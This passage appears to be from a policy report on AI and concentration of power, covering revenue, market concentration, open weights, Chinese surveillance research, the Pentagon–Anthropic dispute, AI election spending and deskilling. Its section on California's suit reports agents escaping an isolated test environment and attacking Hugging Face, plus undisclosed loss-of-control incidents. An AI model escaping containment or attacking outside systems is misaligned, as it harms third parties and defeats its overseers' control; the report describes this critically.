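AI companies' revenue is growing fast enough to sustain the loop between revenue and compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI but grew faster, so revenue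 growth at first eroded OpenAI's lead. The same growth would now widen Anthropic's lead if it continued.

AI revenue exceeds the cost of developing models by a smaller margin than the industry total suggests. Menlo Ventures reports that every dollar spent on developing models this year generates $1.70 of revenue. It estimates development spending at $102.5 billion a year, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper. But the $177 billion in revenue includes money that goes to companies that train no frontier models. The three leading laboratories received $122.7 billion of it, or about $1.20 for each dollar of development, and they also have to pay for the computers that serve their customers.

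Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them computing power. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the companies they backed. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it renting the investor's computers. The developer gets compute before it has earned the money to pay for it, and the cloud company gets a stake and $8 billion in sales. A developer without such a backer has to raise the money elsewhere, and may end up turning to the same few cloud companies.

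Such deals can also weaken a check on developers, because a cloud company has less reason to refuse service to a customer that behaves dangerously if it owns part of that customer. But a developer with two rival cloud companies as shareholders depends less on either of them.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Herbst 2026, *Fourteen to One*). Menlo Ventures estimates that the whole industry spends only about a quarter more than that on developing models each year. A company that can raise so much in a day can keep buying compute through several bad years, which a start-up with a better idea probably cannot.

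The offering also created a large group of very rich people. At the close of the first day's trading, Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had $432 billion between them. The shares fell 8.5 per cent the next day, to less than the households' combined wealth. If the shareholders spent even 1 per cent of the first-day value on politics, that would be more than $4 billion. But they may not agree on how to spend it, and wealth spread over thousands of people is far from control by a very small group.

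A public listing helps outsiders, because American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. As recently as August, analysts had to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's success from other companies' records of business spending, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

### What a bust would do

If investors lost confidence in AI, the weakest companies would run out of money first. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the one in American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railway companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many of them into larger systems.

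In a hypothetical market, five companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, which gives an HHI of 2,250. The two smallest then run out of money.

| What happens to the two smallest | Resulting shares | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They merge with each other and survive | 30, 25, 25, 20 | 2,550 |
| They close, and customers spread over the rest in proportion | 40, 33, 27 | about 3,420 |
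| The largest company buys both | 55, 25, 20 | 4,050 |

Regulators can influence which of these happens, but a bust weakens their position. A buyer can argue that the failing company would otherwise close and lay off its staff. A government worried about its banks may also welcome any buyer with cash. Herbst cites a Federal Reserve report that puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion.

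However, a bust need not favour today's leader in AI. A company that had committed to huge data centres because it expected its revenue to keep growing tenfold could fail before a slower rival with another profitable business. Google has lost ground in API spending, but it could fund AI research from advertising. Newcomers might also benefit from buying bankrupt companies' chips cheaply, although AI chips go out of date much faster than railway track. Wheeler's argument therefore gives more reason to expect fewer companies to remain than to predict which ones.

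### Falling prices and customers who switch

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. Output at the level of GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Anyone who needs only last year's abilities can soon buy them for very little, and this helps a small newspaper or a city auditor as much as a bank.

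Cheap models have so far spread use more than revenue. Open models charge businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a 19 per cent share of use yields

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

of spending, which is exactly the share that Menlo Ventures reports. Nicolas argues that a laboratory doesn't need a position that others can't attack as long as it stays ahead. Each of its models soon becomes a cheap commodity, but by then the customers who pay most have moved on to the next. If so, falling prices do little to weaken the loop between revenue and compute.

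Customers switch between suppliers. Google lost more than half its share of API spending in one year, and Kitson reports that OpenAI regained share from Anthropic among American companies in the summer. Many companies also use several suppliers at once. In the survey Marshall describes, 45 companies had Anthropic's agent platform, but only 17 of them made it their main one.

This makes it risky for a supplier to abuse its position, because customers who already have a second supplier can move work there quickly. But switching can also concentrate power. Between 2025 and 2026 customers moved freely, mostly to the company that was already the largest, and the minimum HHI for API spending rose by about 1,300 points as a result.

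Switching suppliers may also get harder as companies hand over whole tasks to AI agents, which now account for 80 per cent of use on OpenRouter. A company that has built its procedures around one supplier's agents has more to rebuild than one whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot questions.

### Open weights as a remedy

A supplier cannot switch off a model that its customers have downloaded, so open-weight models protect against dependence better than a second closed supplier does. They protect even customers who never use them, because closed suppliers can demand less from customers who could leave.

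Most of this protection currently comes from Chinese models, which account for 89 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi has 61 per cent, DeepSeek 15, Zhipu's GLM 11 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, has 7. These shares give an HHI of about 4,125, so the market for open models is also concentrated, even though they are the alternative to a concentrated market.

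That index overstates Moonshot's power over its users, who can keep running the copies they have. But Moonshot could stop publishing new models, or the Chinese government could tell it to. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Moonshot's Kimi. Without the Chinese models, open-weight models would have been almost twice as far behind. The American government could also cut off the supply of open models. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

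The main objection to open weights is that they make misuse easier. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this with a downloaded copy, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, so by next summer criminals will get an unsupervised system as good as today's best closed ones. Defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before the weights come out, but many organisations are slow to install repairs.

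The strength of the objection depends on the ability in question. Publishing a model that helps people write software or read contracts spreads power at little risk. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, one misuse might outweigh all the benefits of competition. A rule that held back only the most dangerous models would preserve much of the balancing effect, though whoever decided which models were too dangerous would gain some power over the market.

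A second objection is that open models still need hardware that only a few companies make. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, several times what a single AI chip carries. Anyone running such a model therefore has to buy a rack of chips or rent one from a cloud company. The memory comes from the same three manufacturers, and the chips are made with the same lithography machines and packaged in the same plants. Open weights reduce dependence on the companies that train models, but not on ASML or TSMC.

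### What competition policy can reach

Competition authorities have the most influence over models and cloud services, the layers where Akimitsu finds the least concentration. They can block a merger before it does harm. A merger of firms with market shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, so combining firms with 30 and 10 per cent adds 600 points. Authorities can also examine cloud companies' investments in AI developers, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in a 2025 staff report. These investments can give a cloud company some of an owner's influence without a merger that would prompt a review.

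Akimitsu cautions that a company with a large market share may be unable to exploit its customers if newcomers can enter the market easily or the buyers are powerful themselves. Anthropic's 55 per cent of API spending may partly reflect a better product, and breaking up a company because of its market share could slow useful work. The case for intervention is stronger where a company buys its rivals or makes it hard for customers to move their data and procedures elsewhere.

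Authorities can do little further up the chain. American courts cannot order a second company to make leading-edge lithography machines or tell China how much gallium to export, so governments have to create alternatives. This is easier for gallium than for lithography, because gallium is a by-product of aluminium production and needs no mine of its own. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc plants could produce five times the current output of gallium if they installed the equipment to recover it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, so a new producer would probably need a guaranteed price or buyer.

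A second source of chips would make AI developers less dependent on TSMC, but funding it with public money may concentrate power in the government. The American government already holds shares in about forty companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to Herbst. A government that owns part of the chipmaker, regulates AI developers and buys their models for its own offices has more ways to pressure those developers than any private supplier does.

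## Field studies and cases: governments, AI companies and their disputes

A government that buys AI makes its suppliers stronger, and better AI may in turn make the government harder to challenge. Researchers have tested this loop most directly in China, where local police buy facial recognition software from private companies. The American disputes of 2026 provide less clear evidence, but they involve the companies that build today's frontier models.

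### A loop between police and AI companies

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Chinese police buy facial recognition to control unrest, whether it works, and whether the purchases help the companies that sell it. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. To measure innovation, they used the official register where Chinese companies must list new software.

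Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, facial recognition contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. The comparison accounts for each prefecture's lasting features and for changes in its output, population and government revenue. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so police do not seem to have been buying mainly in anticipation.

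A factory closure could still cause both unrest and extra police spending, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition three months later. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the most useful combinations of 18 weather measurements, then looked only at the unrest that these predicted. The effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. However, weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the algorithm also used whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The result also depended on how the algorithm randomly divided the data, with a median of 0.24 over 100 divisions, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

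It is harder to tell whether the software prevented unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Prefectures with more AI could therefore have more unrest even if the AI was working. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly prefectures were affected by weather that usually encourages unrest. With all the controls included, such weather had a 28 per cent smaller effect on unrest where police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI contracts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 54 per cent. AI that police had bought together with high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not detectably reduce it.

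AI contracts from schools, hospitals and other agencies outside public security did not detectably reduce unrest. This makes it less likely that the police result merely reflects local governments that are competent and like new technology. But police who bought AI may also have recruited more informants or changed their tactics, and the contracts would not show this.

The contracts helped the companies. Companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. Around half of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been unusually productive before the contract. They were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a prefecture with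 similar unrest. The product count gives minor tools the same weight as breakthroughs, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most of the new software was a modest advance.

The study documents most of what the economist Avi Goldfarb, quoted in MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, calls "a positive feedback loop". Nobody measured whether the additional software made the police better at preventing unrest, so it is impossible to calculate how strongly the loop reinforces itself. If police buy software in response to unrest and the software prevents unrest, they also have less reason to buy more. This effect may be weak, because security agencies in calm prefectures also bought AI, and their contracts also led to more commercial software.

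Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They also point out that an autocrat's power to seize a successful company discourages innovation and could cancel the effect.

The study also had a smaller result: a year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is field evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep order, which bears on the argument that rulers need people's cooperation. However, the reduction was only in new hires, and the police still needed officers to act on what the software found.

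### Later research on surveillance

The study's data end before large language models came into wide use. Beraja and colleagues have published the data as *Replication Data for: 'AI-tocracy'* (2023), but no independent reanalysis seems to have appeared.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, comes closest to an independent test. It uses separate data on 136,330 protests in China and software that finds cameras in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total, but they suppressed protest within about 200 metres and may have moved some of it a little further away. Both findings agree with *AI-tocracy*. But the link between facial recognition and fewer protests is an association, and other differences between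 cities could explain part of it.

People remain important to Chinese surveillance. Research published by the Social Science Research Council finds that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest in places with more human surveillance agents, while more cameras had no such effect. The agents know their neighbourhoods and try to settle grievances, and they lose points in their performance reviews if they fail to prevent collective action.

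The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary of work by Han Zhang, explains why a ruler would want such reviews. Information does not stop a protest unless someone acts on it, and governments used to have little idea whether local police and neighbourhood workers were patrolling. Those who stayed at home or ignored a neighbour's meeting acted as a small informal check on the government. Monitoring them with technology could remove this check without replacing any of them, so people could lose some leverage well before AI can do their jobs.

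The effects of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but they gradually get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If so, estimates from the first years after a purchase overstate the lasting effect.

Newer systems are meant to predict unrest. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy for AI that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn police of a gathering crowd. A university in Chongqing has designed a system to assess people who petition the government about a grievance. It would rate them as high risk if, for example, they had gone more than a year without steady work or had not left home for a week. It is unclear how many of these systems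 will be deployed. One company in Shenzhen proposed using Meta's open-weight Llama to look for "negative sentiment" on social media, mainly in connection with natural disasters and infrastructure. Once a police force has downloaded an open-weight model, the supplier cannot cut off its access.

Surveillance AI also spreads through trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 international deals up to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215, so neither country dominated the trade.

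| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies made fewer than half as many surveillance AI deals as mature democracies, but 26 per cent of their deals were with China, compared with 9 per cent for mature democracies. They seem especially keen on surveillance AI only relative to how much other advanced technology they import. In years of unrest they were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, but not other advanced technology. Their political institutions tended to weaken at the same time. The software may not be the cause, since a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and sideline its courts for the same reason. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems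 showed no erosion of their electoral institutions. As with oil money, the danger seems greatest where checks on government are already weak.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

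In February 2026, Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the government formally designated the company a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The designation keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so it could cost Anthropic much more than the original contract.

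Because the department had relied on two separate legal grounds, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the department thought the contract allowed. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

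Anthropic's refusal worked like an official's refusal to carry out an order, but it was a weak check because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers and could also punish the company. Easy switching protects customers from abusive suppliers, but it also lets a government get around a supplier's ethical objections. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or force the companies to comply.

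The majority's reasoning reflects the opposite concern, that a private company might gain authority over the armed forces. Congress could address both concerns by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would then include those limits.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the United States, committees called super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z set out to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promote them. This is a direct attempt to use wealth from AI to gain political influence that protects that wealth.

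Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the spending records for The Intercept. According to a summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), much of the money for the biggest network, Leading the Future, came from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI. That network and a rival, Public First, which welcomed the industry's later defeats, spent $50.7 million in the party primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost in June.

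It is unclear whether the money caused Bores to lose, because the total includes spending on both sides and candidates lose primaries for many reasons. He said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and had $34 million left. Only 5 per cent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed also lost. The money may have helped to defeat one prominent supporter of regulation, but it did not get a group of industry-friendly candidates elected. Other donors also responded. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, describes super PACs on both sides of the regulation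 debate, which is an example of a balancing loop.

These results are weak evidence about what much larger sums could do. One per cent of the first-day value of the shares held by Anthropic's founders and employees would be about 85 times what the two networks spent in the primaries. Some kinds of influence also don't show up in election results. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat cannot change who wins, but may earn the winner's goodwill. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent on Bores's race may quietly drop an AI bill. Researchers could look for this by counting the AI bills that legislators introduced before and after the primary, and comparing legislators who expected a difficult election with those who did not.

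Voters can punish a campaign only if they know who paid for it. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

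In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident. The case has only just begun, so the competing claims remain unresolved.

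The investigation has already uncovered some information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the state, which could demand answers, apparently learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew about.

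The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC could each face a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one deceptive statement to each of a million Californians, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could restrain OpenAI more than a fine, provided that someone competent checks whether the company complies.

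Courts may be too slow for a fast-moving industry. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by the time a judge rules. OpenAI had already announced tighter isolation and more monitoring in August, before the state announced its investigation, so the suit cannot have caused those changes, though the prospect of legal trouble may have encouraged them.

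The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Even if the industry blocked new state rules written for AI, an attorney general could still use these older laws. A federal law that barred states from policing AI companies in any way would weaken this check much more.

### Warnings and proposals from OpenAI's leaders

In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster David Senra that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else had no say. He also worried that people who fear losing control of AI would give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this as a veiled reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

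The argument has some merit, since safety rules can concentrate power in whoever enforces them. But Altman runs OpenAI, one of the few companies that could end up with such control, and it keeps its most powerful models closed. His warning is evidence of what he says he wants, but it did not transfer any control to anyone else.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

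Such limits could reduce a research lead, because the leader would have to wait at each one while rivals caught up. They could also protect the leaders, if only the richest companies could afford to demonstrate the safeguards or if the leaders themselves judged who had done so. The proposal is not binding until laboratories sign an agreement. An agreement that let an outside body stop a training run over a company's objections would be much better evidence of restraint.

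### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

In these cases, checks worked best when the people applying them did not depend on those they restrained. The judge in California did not need the Pentagon's approval, and Bonta did not need OpenAI's. Anthropic was in a weaker position because the government it refused was also its customer and could restrict its business. Chinese protesters were weaker still, since the police could buy tools to use against them and no independent court was likely to object.

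The American checks all relied on people whose work AI has not taken over, such as judges, state lawyers and voters. They show that some checks still work in 2026, but not that those checks would keep working under widespread automation. The fall in Chinese police hiring is more relevant to that question, although it concerns only one kind of job.

Prominent disputes are also a poor guide to how often checks work. A dispute becomes public only if someone makes a demand and someone else refuses it. There is no lawsuit to report if a supplier quietly agrees to everything a government wants, or if officials abandon a plan because they expect resistance. If officials considered 100 improper demands on AI suppliers and only ten led to court cases, those cases would not show whether checks had stopped the other 90.

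| Outcome | Weak checks | Strong checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier quietly agrees | 60 | 30 |
| Officials expect resistance and hold back | 30 | 60 |
| A court blocks the demand | 5 | 5 |
| A court allows the demand | 5 | 5 |
| Total stopped | 35 | 65 |

Checks work 35 per cent of the time in one situation and 65 per cent in the other, but a newspaper reader would see the same ten court cases in both and might conclude that checks work half the time. Court cases also tend to be close, because parties usually settle when both can see who would win. The split between the two courts in Anthropic's case is therefore weak evidence about how courts would treat a more blatant abuse.

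*AI-tocracy* largely avoids this problem because it compares places with more and less unrest and uses contracts that never made the news. A similar study of American suppliers could examine every AI contract the Pentagon signed in a given year and record which limits on use each company requested and which it obtained. The Pentagon would have to release the terms, at least to researchers with security clearance. Even then, researchers could not learn from the contracts which demands officials had decided not to make.

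## Field data: lost variety, lost skills and shared outages

No one sues when scientists converge on the same topics or doctors get worse at working without AI. The people affected may not notice, because each is doing better than before. To find such losses, researchers have to measure the user's gains and also either the effect on the whole group or how well the user performs once the AI is taken away.

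### Scientists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, for research that used AI. Their software found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

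To measure variety, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers that used AI and papers that did not, and compared how much of the space each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and they covered less in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use it cluster in those areas.

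This doesn't show that science covers fewer topics overall than it would have without AI. The total range shrinks only if scientists give up other topics to write these similar papers, and comparing two samples can't show whether they did. AI papers also share words such as "neural network", which might make them look closer in subject than they are. It is also uncertain whether AI causes the career benefits, because ambitious scientists may adopt it sooner. However, the benefits remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

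*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, and that much depends on how researchers use it. The two results are compatible because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be one of many about the same well-documented proteins.

### Stories that resemble one another

In the best-known experiment on variety, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and let some of them see one or five plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025) give the figures in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. On a scale where 100 means identical, a story's average similarity to the rest of its group was 89.96 without AI, 0.87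 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five. These increases are modest, about a third of the standard deviation among unaided stories in Wan and Kalman's own experiment.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six other experiments, with 1,017 participants, and also finds that AI lowered the diversity of people's ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Without one outlying result, the estimate falls to 0.66.

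Variety may fall mostly because everyone gets the same help. Doshi and Hauser generated all their plot ideas with identical prompts. Wan and Kalman repeated the experiment with 300 ideas from ten invented AI characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and the stories written with AI were no more alike than those written without it. But they analysed only 97 stories, and estimate that they needed about 165 participants to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed.

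Variety also depends on how people and AI divide the work. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories were more similar in genre when people left the ideas and the outline to AI, with a similarity score of about 0.59 against 0.53 for unaided writing. The score did not rise significantly when people took part in both steps. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found that networks in which people and AI both wrote stories ended up with more variety than networks of only people or only AI.

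So suppliers could probably preserve much of the variety at little cost, for example by giving different users different suggestions. But they may have little commercial reason to do so, because a customer who can judge whether a story is good still can't tell whether many other people received the same plot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that variety keeps falling as more people adopt the same AI agent, so the largest suppliers could do the most to prevent the loss.

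### What remains when the AI is gone

In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and the rest alone. ChatGPT improved its users' work over five days. Without it on days 7 and 30, their creativity returned to its starting level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other group. Because the improvement lasted only while they had ChatGPT, they have a reason to keep paying for it if the price goes up.

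Doctors may have lost some of their skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

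A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in 2025, examined how well doctors work without AI after they get used to having it. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If getting used to AI caused the fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred than before.

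The main weakness is that the study had no group of doctors who never received AI, so changes in the doctors' workload or mix of patients over the same months could have affected the result. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as a demonstrated effect.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

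| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, adenomas found | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, less experienced, polyps found | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps found | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was removed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, just below that range.

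Both studies may still be right. AI helps most with small adenomas, and the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny growths without affecting the result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six people. Lasting skill loss from AI is plausible, but in colonoscopy only one uncontrolled comparison supports it, and one trial did not find it.

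There is somewhat broader evidence that people rely too much on AI while using it. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will catch the system's mistakes.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A hospital might instead ask a second AI model to check the first. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In the other, with 349 models and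 about 12,000 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

More accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. In the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement, while having the same developer went with 2.2 points more. In the second set, the increases were 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 points for having the same developer.

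Two models can agree more often when both are wrong and still share fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are both wrong on 10 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases, so they share mistakes on 5 per cent of questions. If two better models are both wrong on only 4 per cent but give the same wrong answer in four-fifths of those cases, they share mistakes on 3.2 per cent. The better pair is safer to use, but disagreement exposes only a fifth of the cases where both models are wrong, compared with half for the first pair.

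Later work tested how much a group of models adds.

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.
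- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent (confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1). An estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2.3 per cent.

The answer key may have been wrong for some of Chen's 17 problems, which would look exactly like a shared failure. The finding about pairs is still useful, because a buyer who tests suppliers two at a time could underestimate how often all of them fail at once.

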